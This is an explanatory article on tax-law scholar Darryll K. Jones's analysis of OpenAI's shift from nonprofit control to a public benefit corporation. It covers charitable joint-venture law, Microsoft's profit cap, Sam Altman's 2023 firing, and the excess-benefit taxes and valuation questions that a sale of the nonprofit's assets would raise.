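# Darryll K. Jones on OpenAI's Nonprofit-to-For-Profit Restructuring

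## Who is Darryll K. Jones, and what was OpenAI trying to change?

Darryll K. Jones is an American law professor who specialises in the taxation of charities. From about 2023 to 2025, he wrote about OpenAI, the artificial intelligence company that makes ChatGPT, and its attempt to free its business from the charity that set it up.

OpenAI had an unusual structure, with a charity at the top and, beneath it, a business in which Microsoft, employees and other investors held rights to profit. By late 2024 that business was worth about $160 billion and needed more money than investors would put in on the existing terms. Lawyers had argued since the 1980s over whether a charity can take profit-seeking partners and still serve the public, and many of the cases involved hospitals. Jones treated OpenAI as a new and much larger case. He believed its directors' stated intentions but was still gloomy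 about the outcome. "The lion may lie down with the lamb for a while," he wrote, but it will eat the lamb once food, meaning investors' capital, is scarce.

### Jones's career and writings

Jones earned his law degree and a master's in taxation at the University of Florida, then spent five years as a US Army lawyer and worked as in-house counsel for two universities before becoming a full-time scholar. He taught at the University of Pittsburgh until 2006 and at Stetson University until 2009. Since then he has taught at Florida A&M University's College of Law in Orlando, where he was also interim dean for six months from July 2015, according to his faculty page, Florida A&M University's *Darryll Jones*. He wrote *The Tax Law of Charities and Other Exempt Organizations* with Steven Willis, David Brennen and Beverly Moran. The fourth edition of this casebook (a textbook of court decisions and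 commentary) appeared in 2020. The American Bar Association's committee on nonprofit organisations gave him its academic award in 2025, according to Miller (2025), *FAMU College of Law Professor Darryll K. Jones Honored with National Recognition*.

Jones's older articles are a good guide to his later view of OpenAI. Around 2000 he was writing about joint ventures, the partnerships that nonprofit hospitals formed with for-profit companies to raise capital. The leading case was *Redlands*, decided in 1999. The nonprofit's only activity was taking part in a joint venture with a for-profit company, and the court held that it did not qualify for tax exemption. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *IRS Wins Redlands Case* (1999), pointed out that a hospital in an earlier ruling had kept its exemption largely because it kept control of its venture. The firm also thought the risk of losing exemption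 might be smaller for a charity with only a minor part of its work in a venture. If such a charity lacked control, it would arguably owe tax on its income from the venture but stay exempt.

Jones published on the questions *Redlands* had left open (2000), the "harder realities" of joint ventures (2002), how taxable and exempt partners may split profits (2005) and profit-taking by third parties (2007). The university's list of his work, which seems to date from 2023, also includes an unfinished article, *Private Inurement in a Brave New World*, whose subtitle describes OpenAI's arrangement as a "whole hospital" venture, in which the nonprofit puts its entire operation into the partnership. He later wrote that OpenAI's charity had "invested its entire tax-exempt self" in the venture with Microsoft. If he was right, OpenAI belonged in the riskier category, where a charity that loses control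 can lose its exemption.

He has also been a prolific blogger. TaxProf Blog announced the launch of the Nonprofit Law Prof Blog on 11 December 2007, with Jones (then at Stetson) and Brennen (then at the University of Georgia) as its editors. By spring 2016 it had fifteen editors, all named in Justia's *May 2016 Howard University School of Law Top Blawgs* (2016). Typepad, which hosted it and dozens of sister blogs, closed on 30 September 2025, according to The National Jurist's *TaxProf Blog gets new life on AALS website*. Within two weeks of Typepad announcing the closure, the legal publishing company LexBlog had secured copies of 51 blogs from the network, with more than 220,000 posts, as it reported in *Update On Migration of Typepad Hosted Legal Publishing*. It then rehosted sixteen of the blogs, according to LawSites' *As Typepad Shuts Down, LexBlog Launches Rescue Operation* (2025).

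The Nonprofit Law Prof Blog now appears on LexBlog, where its editors were still posting in the autumn of 2026. Jones's posts from the blog's Typepad years are harder to trace because Typepad deleted the content it hosted, and the nonprofit-law page of the Open Legal Blog Archive opens with posts from 2026. Jones also writes a Substack newsletter, *Jonesing on Nonprofits*, where he published a dozen posts in about ten days in the summer of 2025, on topics from church politicking to hospitals that buy naming rights.

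Jones's fullest treatment of OpenAI is a law review essay, *Public Benefit and Private Profit*, in volume 54 of the *Southwestern Law Review* (2025). He had already written a shorter article for Bloomberg Law on how a charity may sell its assets, *OpenAI Case Shows Complexity of Navigating Nonprofit Conversions* (8 November 2024), and given Fortune an interview that appeared on 23 November. He consulted most of the essay's web sources in October 2024 and added a few from the end of March 2025, including a report that the business was worth $300 billion. OpenAI still planned to end the charity's control at that time, and Jones called the change a fait accompli. OpenAI dropped that part of the plan in May 2025.

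### OpenAI's structure from 2015 to 2025

In December 2015 OpenAI's founders set up OpenAI, Inc., a Delaware nonprofit, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, recognised it as a charity the following year. In 2019 the charity created a business beneath it that could sell investors a capped share of future profit. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that this business would become a public benefit corporation (PBC), a type of for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and that the nonprofit would give up control and concentrate on making grants. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification* (2025) criticised this plan for reversing the existing structure. In May 2025 the board decided that the business would still become a PBC but the nonprofit would keep control of it. OpenAI announced the new structure on 28 October 2025, after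 the attorneys general of California and Delaware had won concessions, and the nonprofit was renamed the OpenAI Foundation.

It helps to follow control and money separately. Jones reprinted OpenAI's own chart of the arrangement as it stood in 2024. On the control side, a board of directors runs the charity, the charity wholly owns a small company by the name of OpenAI GP LLC, and that company controls OpenAI Global, LLC, the capped-profit business. The money takes another route. The charity, the employees and the investors are joint owners of a holding company, the holding company is the majority owner of OpenAI Global, and Microsoft has a minority economic interest, meaning a right to profit without a right to run things. An investor could therefore have a claim on billions of dollars and no say over how the business earned them. (Jones writes "OpenAI (c)(3)" for the charity and "OpenAI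 JV" for the business.)

Under OpenAI's December 2024 plan, the charity would no longer have controlled the business. OpenAI said it needed the change to raise capital. The business had by then attracted an estimated $20 billion or more under the capped-return arrangement, according to ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication on competition and corporate power. OpenAI wrote that investors now wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness", meaning ordinary shares with no cap on returns. Jones, relying on press reports, wrote that investors had insisted on ending both the cap and charitable governance.

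*The OpenAI Governance Transition*, an account of the restructuring, notes that SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, made part of its $40 billion investment of April 2025 conditional on OpenAI becoming a public benefit corporation (PBC) or making a similar change. OpenAI then became a PBC with the nonprofit still formally in control. Jones was right that a PBC was coming, but this outcome counts against his claim that OpenAI could not raise the capital it needed while a charity governed it. Critics question how much control the charity has in practice. *OpenAI Report Card*, for example, points out that nearly the same people sit on both boards.

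Press reports usually call the restructuring a "conversion", a word Jones objected to in his Bloomberg Law article. An ordinary business converts when its owners change its legal form and go on owning it. A charity cannot do this, because once it exists "it must forever exist as such—or not at all". It can sell some or all of its assets to a for-profit buyer, but the proceeds remain charitable permanently. Jones's essay is less precise, and describes the charity as shedding its tax-exempt status and reorganising itself as a PBC. By the reasoning in his article, that could not happen, and it did not. The business changed its legal form, and the charity founded in 2015 still exists under its new name.

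### The legal terms

Here, a charity is an organisation exempt from US income tax under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code because it serves a public rather than a private interest. OpenAI's nonprofit is both a charity and a Delaware corporation, so it answers to the IRS for its exemption and to state officials for the use of its assets.

Charities may make large profits. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder and donor who later sued the company, compared it to a group that raises funds to save the Amazon rainforest and then becomes a lumber company. Jones thought the comparison rested mostly on the size of the profits, and that large profits alone don't show an organization isn't a charity. If they did, Harvard could not be tax-exempt. Fortune (2026) made the same point in its coverage of Musk's case. But a nonprofit may not pay out its profits to the people who control it, a rule the legal scholar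 Henry Hansmann named the nondistribution constraint. Since 1998 the IRS has accepted that a charity's business partners may take profits from a joint venture, provided the charity keeps control and the venture serves the charity's purposes.

Two narrower rules limit how a charity's assets can benefit private parties. If OpenAI's nonprofit paid one of its directors twice what the job was worth, that would be private inurement, the flow of a charity's earnings to an insider. Lawyers traditionally treat the ban on inurement as absolute, which explains the title of Jones's 2000 article, *The Scintilla of Individual Profit*. If the nonprofit licensed valuable software for next to nothing to an outside firm with no influence over it, there would be no inurement, because no insider would gain, but the firm would receive a private benefit. The law tolerates private benefit only when it is incidental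 to the charity's work, as when a computer maker earns its usual margin on machines that a charity buys. Because price matters a great deal under both rules, lawyers advise charities to bargain at arm's length and pay for independent valuations. Microsoft is hard to classify because it was formally an outsider but had supplied much of the money that funded the business.

A charity's directors are fiduciaries, people with a legal duty to act in the interests of others. Their usual duties are care and loyalty. Many nonprofit lawyers add obedience to the organisation's purpose, though its standing is in dispute. In a 2026 article, Andrew Faul and Muthusami Kumaran examine whether it should remain a separate duty, according to the abstract in the Open Legal Blog Archive.

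Jones prefers to call the directors "trustees", and he thinks they serve the taxpayers. He considers taxpayers the real owners of a charity's assets because they helped pay for them through the charity's tax exemption and its donors' deductions. The more common view is that directors serve the public at large or the charity's purpose. Which view one takes affects what counts as a loss. For an owner who has paid for an asset, the main risk in a sale is a low price, and most of Jones's Bloomberg Law article is about price and process. Horwitz, Aprill and Chan Loui (2024), three professors of nonprofit law who wrote in the same month, started from OpenAI's promise to build AI that is safe and benefits everyone. On that view, the main concern is the loss of control itself, and even a generous price might not make up for it.

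A PBC is a for-profit company that pays tax, has shareholders and may distribute as much profit as it likes. It differs from an ordinary company in what its directors must take into account. A speaker on a podcast from Lawfare, a site on law and national security, said a PBC falls between a nonprofit and an ordinary corporation because its managers must balance shareholders' financial interests against a social purpose in the company's charter. Jones describes a weaker duty, under which investors need only consider the public good while they pursue profit first. The difference matters because a director can consider the public interest and still decide against it every time.

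Shareholders who think directors have betrayed them can often sue. A charity has no shareholders, and its donors cannot take their place. In most cases only a fellow fiduciary or the state attorney general has standing (the legal right to bring the claim), as ProMarket's *Does Elon Musk's Lawsuit Against OpenAI Have Merit* (2024) explained when it called Musk the wrong person to bring his lawsuit. For OpenAI, the relevant attorneys general were those of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters. The taxpayers whom Jones regards as the real owners cannot ordinarily sue, so they depend on those two offices to do it for them.

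## How could a charity share profits with Microsoft, and what did Altman's firing show?

Jones answered Musk's rainforest comparison by arguing that charities need profit. Donors are few and government grants uncertain, he wrote, so a charity pays market prices for most of what it uses, and it ought to build up reserves so that its good works last. He called profit "a necessity, not a reason for suspicion". He brought up Harvard because the amount of profit makes no difference to him. He cares about where it comes from. Treasury regulations let a charity run a business, even as a large part of what it does, if the business furthers the charity's purpose. Harvard, for example, can charge tuition because its purpose is to teach.

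But the lumber company would be just as bad if it made a small profit, because it sells the forest it was founded to protect. Jones doesn't fully answer this objection, although his own description of OpenAI's mission could support it. He compared OpenAI to a charity looking for a cure for a fatal disease. The charity would make the cure available to everyone, even if it could sell it for a fortune, but only once it was sure it wasn't releasing a virus instead. On this account, openness and safety both cost money. *Elon Musk's lawsuit could be the least of OpenAI's problems* (Hetzner, 2024) reported that by late 2024 OpenAI was publishing less about its models and had signed exclusive deals with commercial partners. Jones lists Microsoft's exclusive licence among the terms of its investment, but he doesn't explain how it fits with OpenAI's goal, as he understood it, of creating public domain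 technology.

Jones thought OpenAI's profit and charitable aims mostly coincided, since an ordinary technology company would also want to distribute its product widely and safely. He told Fortune that profit and mission "aren't necessarily mutually exclusive", and that a clash between them need not be a problem so long as the nonprofit's goal takes precedence. He guessed that this was one reason neither the IRS nor any attorney general had publicly challenged OpenAI. It therefore matters who decides when the two clash, and the law on charities' joint ventures developed around that question.

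### From one play to a whole hospital

In the 1970s the IRS thought that a charity could not take profit-seeking partners. *Whole Hospital Joint Ventures*, a text by Salins, Kindell and Friedlander of the IRS staff, cites a 1975 memorandum for this view. In a limited partnership, the general partner runs the business and the limited partners invest without managing it. The general partner has a duty to advance the limited partners' interests, and the IRS's lawyers considered that duty incompatible with a charity's duty to serve only charitable purposes.

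Plumstead Theatre Society, a small theatre company in Los Angeles, changed this. In 1977 it agreed to co-produce the play *First Monday in October* with the Kennedy Center in Washington. It had trouble raising its half of the money, so it formed a limited partnership with two individuals and a for-profit company, who invested $100,000 and took on 63.5% of any profit or loss. The play closed at a loss. The IRS refused Plumstead tax exemption, partly because it thought Plumstead served private interests, and Plumstead went to court.

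In *Plumstead Theatre Socy., Inc. v. Comm* (1980), the U.S. Tax Court ruled for Plumstead based on the terms of the deal. The investors had paid a reasonable price at arm's length, and Plumstead did not have to repay them out of its own funds. The investors had no say in how Plumstead ran its affairs and no interest in any other play. The Ninth Circuit agreed in *Plumstead Theatre Society, Inc. v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (1982), noting that the partnership agreement reserved full management control to Plumstead.

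In 1983 the IRS accepted that a charity could form a partnership with investors if it passed a new test. According to Salins and colleagues, the partnership had to serve the charity's purpose, and its terms had to let the charity act exclusively for that purpose, with no more than incidental benefit to the investors. Jones dates the change to 1998, which is fifteen years too late for joint ventures in general. The IRS's 1998 decision was narrower. It covered charities that put everything they own into one venture, as OpenAI later did, whereas Plumstead had sold a share in a single play.

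The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 98-15* (1998) describes two imaginary charities, each of which transfers its hospital to a company it owns jointly with a for-profit hospital chain. The first charity keeps its tax exemption. It appoints three of the company's five board members, and the governing documents require the board to put the community's health ahead of profit. A board majority must approve major decisions, including budgets, payouts and the choice of key executives. An unrelated firm manages the hospital from day to day.

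The second charity appoints only three of the six board members, so it cannot start a new programme without the vote of at least one member chosen by its partner. No document binds the company to charitable purposes. A subsidiary of the partner manages the hospital and can renew its own contract, and the two top executives used to work for the partner. The IRS noted that the charity's board members would get most of their information from those executives. This charity loses its exemption, even though both companies divide profits by the same rule. Mondaq reported that the IRS then applied the same test to a smaller venture in *Redlands* and won.

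OpenAI's arrangement resembled the first hospital's. When OpenAI (2019) announced its capped-profit business, it said the nonprofit's board would control the business and that all investors and employees signed an agreement putting the mission first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". Only a minority of directors could hold a stake in the business. Those who did could not vote on decisions where the mission might conflict with investors' interests, including decisions about payouts.

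### How high was Microsoft's cap?

Jones calculated Microsoft's maximum payout as $1.3 trillion by applying a cap of 100 times to its $13 billion investment. He called a limit that high "theoretical, at best", and thought Microsoft looked like a venture fund with preferred shares. His source for the cap is OpenAI's 2019 announcement, which applies the 100-times figure only to the first round of investors. OpenAI negotiated each investor's cap separately and expected later ones to be lower. Microsoft invested the $13 billion between 2019 and 2023, according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*.

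A much lower figure came out in court in May 2026. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reported that Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 gave a target return of $92 billion. That is about seven times the investment. According to California Insider, the target was to grow with inflation and by a further 20% a year from 2025. A blog post, *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, cites 2023 press reports that the cap would also rise by 20% a year from 2025, so the target and the cap are very probably the same number.

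Such a cap would matter only if OpenAI made enough profit for Microsoft to reach it. *Who Owns OpenAI?* (2024), a Money Stuff column by Bloomberg's Matt Levine, set out the profit shares reported by The Wall Street Journal. Microsoft would get nothing from the first $194 million of profit, 75% of the next $17.3 billion, and then 49% until it reached its cap. While Microsoft was getting 49%, employees would get 41%, other investors 8% and the nonprofit 2%. Above the cap, all the profit would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's financial stake therefore lay almost entirely in profits that OpenAI might never make. In the IRS's hospital examples, each owner's returns were in proportion to what it had put in. But the IRS weighed all the circumstances, so OpenAI would not necessarily have lost its exemption over this difference alone.

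Levine did not know what Microsoft's cap was, so he assumed 10 times for illustration, or $137.5 billion on an investment of $13.75 billion. Microsoft would have received about $13 billion by the time OpenAI's lifetime profits reached $17.5 billion, and would need another $124.5 billion to reach the cap. At a 49% share, that would take about $254 billion of further profit, for a total of about $272 billion. A different assumed cap would give a very different total. People have since repeated the $272 billion as Levine's estimate of the cap itself, rather than the total profit at which his assumed cap would take effect, among them the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*.

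| Cap on Microsoft's return | Most that Microsoft could receive | OpenAI's lifetime profit at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times (the first-round cap of 2019) | $1.3 trillion | about $2.6 trillion |
| 10 times (an assumption for illustration) | $137.5 billion | about $272 billion |
| About 7 times (Microsoft's target in early 2023) | $92 billion | about $179 billion |

A limit of $92 billion looks reachable. Investors valued the business at $157 billion in October 2024 and at $300 billion by the following March, so they presumably expected profits large enough for Microsoft's cap to take effect. Jones is closer to being right over a long period, because the cap rises every year. Leaving inflation aside, a $92 billion cap that grows by 20% a year doubles in about four years and passes $1.3 trillion after fifteen.

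The lower figure also weakens a step in Jones's argument about human selfishness. He was struck that investors insisted on removing a limit they might never reach. If the limit was within reach, they had an ordinary commercial reason to object. Some investors also had a quarrel with Microsoft. Holmes, Drew and Koehn reported in *Why Microsoft Will Likely Keep Its Iron Grip on OpenAI’s Future Profits* that Microsoft's large share of future profits lowered the value of newer investors' shares, and that some of those investors hoped it would give up that share. Microsoft could veto any change.

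### Altman's firing and return

The first hospital's board kept some decisions for itself, including the choice of key executives. In November 2023 the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit used the same power to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive, but they took him back within days.

According to Jones, the directors believed that Altman had sacrificed the charitable mission to make profits faster for investors. Researchers with a financial stake in the business, and with job offers from Microsoft, threatened to resign unless the board reinstated him. OpenAI could not operate without them, so the directors "had no choice". They reappointed Altman "and then promptly resigned". Jones concluded that the nonprofit had legal control but that Microsoft, which "engineered [Altman's] return", had "more potent economic control".

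The joint venture itself had helped to create this weakness. A charity cannot give its staff a share in its own profits, but the business beneath it could, and so the people on whom the charitable work depended stood to gain from commercial success. (Jones calls these stakes stock options. The article he cites describes them as profit participation units, which are claims on future profits.)

The board gave a different reason for the dismissal, saying Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (quoted in Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*). Later testimony fits that reason. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said under oath that Altman had wrongly told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the company's internal safety board. Tasha McCauley, one of the directors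 who dismissed him, spoke of "buckets of concerns" about his leadership and described a similar false assurance about the launch of GPT-4 Turbo in India, according to The Next Web. Both women testified in Musk's lawsuit, which a jury rejected in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

The board did not complain that Altman was enriching investors, so Jones gave it a motive that goes beyond its own explanation. He was still right that the mission was at stake, because directors who have promised safe AI cannot keep that promise if their chief executive misinforms people about safety reviews. The IRS had seen a related danger in the second hospital, where the charity's board members would depend for information on executives with ties to the for-profit side.

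"Engineered" is too strong a word for Microsoft's part. One source Jones cites for it, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Governance Lessons from the OpenAI Controversy*, focuses on the workforce's "overwhelming opposition" to the firing and does not mention Microsoft by name. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, did testify in 2026 that he had proposed new directors. He said they were "mostly general business leaders" because he didn't think safety was the challenge. According to California Insider, Bret Taylor, who chairs the foundation, said that the outgoing board technically appointed the new one.

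Microsoft's leverage came through the staff. Its job offers made their threat to leave credible, because without them the staff would have given up valuable stakes and had nowhere to continue the project. But the offers would have had little effect if the staff had wanted to stay. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, similarly argues that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic have both tried to restrain their shareholders, but that the power of other stakeholders will probably still push them towards profit.

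Jones's claim that the directors resigned is also too sweeping. McCauley, Helen Toner and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, left the board. Adam D'Angelo, who had also voted to dismiss Altman, stayed.

### Did the directors have a choice?

Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz (2024), in *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, a summary of their article "Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries", argue that OpenAI's directors owed their duties to the nonprofit in light of its charitable purposes. Most of the directors who removed Altman had no financial interest in the business and seemed worried that they could no longer supervise him. Aprill and colleagues write that, if so, the directors were "acting responsibly". They give less weight to the protest letter that almost all the employees signed, because the employees stood to profit from a business then worth $80 billion to $90 billion.

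On this view the directors could not treat the company's survival as an end in itself, but Jones's explanation of their retreat is roughly that they did. Still, a director who cared only about the mission might have voted to take Altman back. Otherwise the researchers would have gone to Microsoft, where they could have continued much the same work with no charity in control. Keeping some influence over that work was arguably better for the public than having full control of a laboratory the researchers had left.

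Benjamin Leff, a scholar of nonprofit law, wrote about the crisis for ProMarket. He saw the directors' ability to remove Altman over Microsoft's obvious objection as the clearest evidence that the structure was legally proper, but he thought their almost immediate reversal cast doubt on whether it could protect the mission. Perhaps, he suggested, the IRS's control test puts too much weight on formal matters, such as whether directors have money at stake, and too little on who really holds power. Or perhaps, he wrote, the directors simply changed their minds.

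Leff's analysis is weak in how it classifies Microsoft. He describes an insider as someone in a position to influence a charity, but he treats Microsoft as an outsider because it did not formally control the venture. This matters because an outsider's profits fall under the looser rule on private benefit, for which the IRS has no penalty milder than revoking the charity's exemption. If Jones is even partly right about economic control, it is hard to argue that Microsoft could not influence the nonprofit, and the stricter rules for insiders, including section 4958, might have applied to it.

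The law already leaves some room for Jones's distinction between legal and economic control. In its 1998 ruling, the IRS cited *est of Hawaii*, a 1979 case in which several for-profit companies controlled a nonprofit through contracts. The companies had no formal power over the nonprofit, and the payments they received were reasonable, but the Tax Court found that they could use it as an "instrument" for their own purposes and held that it did not qualify for exemption. An official who wanted to challenge OpenAI could have built a case on Microsoft's hold over OpenAI's money and, indirectly, its staff. OpenAI could have replied that its directors had defied Microsoft, though only for a few days.

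Leff continued to support the control test. He thought social enterprises had their best chance when disinterested directors with a duty to the mission were in charge, and that founders who wanted more certainty could limit the directors' discretion in advance. Leff wrote that if Musk thought open-source release was essential, OpenAI's founding documents should have clearly required it. The certificate of incorporation, which Aprill and colleagues quote, does provide that the corporation "will seek to open source technology for the public when applicable", but the directors decide when that is.

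## What would a fair sale of OpenAI's charitable assets have required?

A year after OpenAI's directors took Altman back, the company was preparing to end the charity's control of the business. A charity can sell its assets but cannot become a for-profit company, so Jones explained in a November 2024 Bloomberg Law article how to sell them lawfully.

A charity's directors have a conflict of interest when they will also own shares in the company buying its assets. They owe taxpayers, whom Jones considered the real owners, the best price they can get, but as future shareholders they want the company to pay as little as possible. Jones thought it would be bad policy to forbid these sales altogether. He explained that the law instead requires both a fair price and a fair process.

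### How a conflicted board can sell

A fair price is at least fair market value, the amount a willing and informed buyer and seller would agree on if neither were under pressure. Jones admitted that this is easy to state but hard to work out, so he heavily emphasized the bargaining process. If people without a conflict of interest bargain properly, the law typically treats the price they reach as fair without further proof.

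A good price doesn't always excuse a bad process, though. Jones's example was *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, a Delaware case from 1985. The directors of Trans Union, a company that leased railway cars, agreed to sell it for well above its market price after a two-hour meeting, without studying what it was worth. The court held that they had breached their duties. They had been careless rather than self-interested, so the case is most relevant to the directors who remain after a conflicted colleague has withdrawn from the decision, since they must still find out what they are selling.

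Jones referred readers to Treasury Regulation 53.4958-6 for the details of a fair process. Under this rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2019), the IRS presumes that an insider paid fair market value if the charity has taken certain steps. One step is to have people with no conflict of interest approve the sale in advance. They can be the whole board, a committee of it or, where state law allows, others whom the board authorises. The rule excludes the insider who stands to gain, the insider's relatives, anyone who works under the insider or whose pay the insider approves, and anyone with a material financial interest in the deal. It also excludes people who trade favours by approving each other's transactions. A conflicted director may attend to answer questions but must leave before the debate and the vote.

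Before deciding, the approving body must have good evidence of value, such as current independent appraisals of all the property or offers from open bidding. It must also record the terms, who took part in the debate and the vote, what evidence they used and what any member with a conflict of interest did. It must prepare these records by its next meeting or within 60 days after its final action, whichever is later. If it chooses a value outside the range its evidence supports, it must record why.

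The IRS can still challenge the price after all this, but only with evidence strong enough to undermine the charity's valuation data. If the price was a fixed sum, the IRS may use only facts that existed when the parties signed the contract. OpenAI's business nearly doubled in value between October 2024 and March 2025. Directors who had sold for a fixed sum in October would not have had to answer for the later rise.

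The regulation is optional, though Jones wrote as if it were a list of legal requirements. A charity that ignores it loses the presumption, but under the regulation, nobody may infer from this alone that the deal was unfair. His practical advice is still sound, since few directors would want to defend a sale of this size without the presumption.

Jones thought OpenAI was well placed to follow this procedure. Most of its directors were outsiders who would have no financial interest in the buyer, so the charity didn't have to bring in substitutes, though he thought doing so might be wise given the scrutiny. Altman would reportedly take shares in the buyer, so he could take part only as a buyer. The board had also hired valuation experts. Jones concluded that recusal and expert valuation would "greatly increase the likelihood" that the deal would succeed without undue challenge under federal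 tax law or state law.

The forecast depends on the other directors being free of conflicts. The charity's 2024 tax form, OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, lists nine voting directors including Altman, and outsiders had little means of checking the other eight for conflicts. The House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to Altman about his undisclosed investments in start-ups. It said it understood that the board had set up an audit committee to review the potential conflicts of directors and officers, but OpenAI had not disclosed the details. The regulation also does not cover every kind of dependence. A director who owed his or her seat to Altman's return in 2023 could still have voted if he or she had no money at stake and drew no pay that Altman approved.

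### What the IRS would see

Jones described Schedule N as the IRS's main tool for policing these sales. A charity attaches it to Form 990, its annual public return, when it closes down or disposes of more than a quarter of its net assets. The charity must explain how it determined fair market value and disclose whether its directors have become owners of the successor. Jones thought the prospect of answering these questions "should be enough to stimulate very careful planning".

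That may be so, but the answers arrive after the sale. OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, and The New York Times reported on the charity's 2025 return in December 2026, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Schedule N can help the IRS punish a bad sale, and having to fill it in may deter one, but it gives the public no chance to object beforehand.

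Anyone can also send the IRS a complaint, as the watchdog group the Midas Project did about OpenAI in 2025. Federal law keeps tax examinations confidential, so the IRS cannot tell a complainant whether it has opened one. The public would probably learn of an outcome only if the IRS revoked OpenAI's exemption or the two sides went to court.

### A hypothetical sale at too low a price

In 1996, Congress added section 4958 to the tax code to penalise deals that favour insiders. The IRS's *Taxes on Excess Benefit Transactions*, part of the agency's staff manual, calls the penalty an "intermediate sanction" because it is milder than revoking a charity's exemption. Jones mentioned "substantial but avoidable" taxes without giving the rates. The following example is invented but uses the rates in force in April 2026, as set out in PolicyRisk's *Taxes on Excess Benefit Transactions*.

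Suppose a charity sells an asset worth $40 billion for $30 billion to a new corporation in which the charity's insiders hold 40% of the votes. The corporation has received $10 billion more than it paid, and this difference is the excess benefit.

| Tax under section 4958 | Who owes it | Amount in this example |
|---|---|---|
| 25% of the excess | The insider who benefited, here the buyer | $2.5 billion |
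| 200% of the excess, if the insider does not put the deal right in time | The same insider | $20 billion |
| 10% of the excess, up to $20,000 for each transaction | Directors and officers who knowingly took part | $20,000 |

The taxes go to the government, not the charity. To correct the deal, the buyer would have to pay the charity the missing $10 billion with interest. It would have to use cash or an equivalent, or return the asset if the charity agreed, so it could not issue the charity more of its own shares. Missouri Southern State University's *Reg. 53.4958-1 Taxes on Excess Benefit Transactions* reproduces a rule that gives the insider 90 days after the IRS mails its formal notice to correct the deal and escape the 200% tax. The buyer would pay a total of about $12.5 billion plus interest if it corrected the deal, but would owe $22.5 billion in tax on a $10 billion gain if it refused.

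The buyer owes these taxes only because it counts as an insider itself. A corporation counts as an insider when a charity's insiders and their families together own more than 35% of the corporation's voting power. If they held 20% of the buyer's votes in the example, the buyer would not be an insider under this rule. The IRS might still pursue the individuals, since the law covers benefits that reach an insider "directly or indirectly". If they also owned 20% of the shares, their part of the gain would be $2 billion and the first tax on it would be $500 million. The remaining $8 billion would fall outside section 4958, even though the charity's total loss would be the same.

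The 35% test could easily have failed to cover a sale of OpenAI, because Altman and any other insiders would have shared ownership of the new company with many outside investors. But the IRS could also have relied on the rule that anyone in a position to exercise substantial influence over the charity in the five years before the sale is an insider, even if they have since left. Altman was plainly in such a position. If the buyer was an existing company, or if Microsoft was among those who gained, the dispute would have been over how much influence that company or Microsoft had over the charity.

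The $20,000 limit weakens Jones's claim that failure would have significant consequences. It applies to the whole transaction, so directors who approved a $10 billion giveaway would together owe at most $20,000, and those who had reasonable cause and had not acted wilfully would owe nothing. The heavy penalties fall on insiders who gain. Jones relied on the disinterested directors to get a fair price, but section 4958 would penalize them very little if they didn't. They would have more to fear from state law and damage to their reputations.

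If a sale escaped section 4958, the IRS could still revoke the charity's exemption. The IRS's *Excise tax on excess benefit transactions* confirms that the agency can also propose revocation when the section's taxes do apply. But revocation would punish the charity that had just been underpaid.

The IRS would also have to win a dispute over OpenAI's value. It lost such a dispute in *Caracci v. Commissioner*, a case listed in Counsel Stack's *Taxes on excess benefit transactions*, over home-care agencies that were much easier to value than OpenAI. A Mississippi family had moved the nonprofit agencies it ran into companies it owned, which took over the agencies' debts in exchange. The agencies had a history of losses, but the IRS decided that they were worth more than their debts and imposed taxes under section 4958. A federal appeals court rejected the IRS's valuation in 2006 and threw out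 the taxes.

### What was the nonprofit's stake worth?

Jones doubted that OpenAI would try to underpay. He told Hetzner that "it's going to be difficult for them to lowball the price" after they had "talked up how great their technology is". He expected OpenAI and Microsoft to be generous because a government investigation would take time that neither could spare in a race with competitors.

The available figures left plenty of room for disagreement. The nonprofit's tax return for 2023 listed net assets of $21 million, while investors had just valued the business at $157 billion. Robert Weissman, president of the advocacy group Public Citizen, argued that the public should be paid for the loss of control, which he valued at 20% of the business, or a little over $31 billion.

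The $21 million was an accounting figure and gave almost no indication of the market value of the nonprofit's rights. The $157 billion was the value of the whole business, much of which belonged to others. Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* reported that even valuation experts could not tell whether the nonprofit was owed closer to $1 billion or $100 billion. It was unclear what the nonprofit owned. OpenAI had told the IRS that the nonprofit had no "controlled entities" as the tax code defines them, which suggests that the nonprofit was not entitled to most of the profits or capital of the business it governed.

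The value of the nonprofit's right to profits above the investors' caps depends almost entirely on how likely an extraordinary success is. If there is one chance in a hundred that profits above the caps will be worth $1 trillion in today's money, the right is worth $10 billion. At one chance in ten, it is worth $100 billion. The best argument for Jones's remark is that OpenAI's publicity is evidence about those odds. After telling investors it may transform the world economy, the company would have difficulty persuading the IRS that profits above the caps are unrealistic. It could, however, point to its losses, which a forecast cited in Jones's essay put at about $5 billion for 2024.

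His remark is less convincing if the charity is paid in shares, as the press expected and as OpenAI proposed in December 2024. Suppose the charity gives up its rights for a quarter of the new company. If the company doubles in value, so do the charity's shares, so a high valuation makes the deal look generous without showing that a quarter was the right proportion. The nonprofit started 2025 with about $14 million on hand and ended it with a reported stake of about $167 billion, according to Slashdot. That is far above the low end of Transformer's range, but it doesn't show whether the charity got its fair share. Critics writing in Fortune (2026) objected that no independent appraiser had confirmed it.

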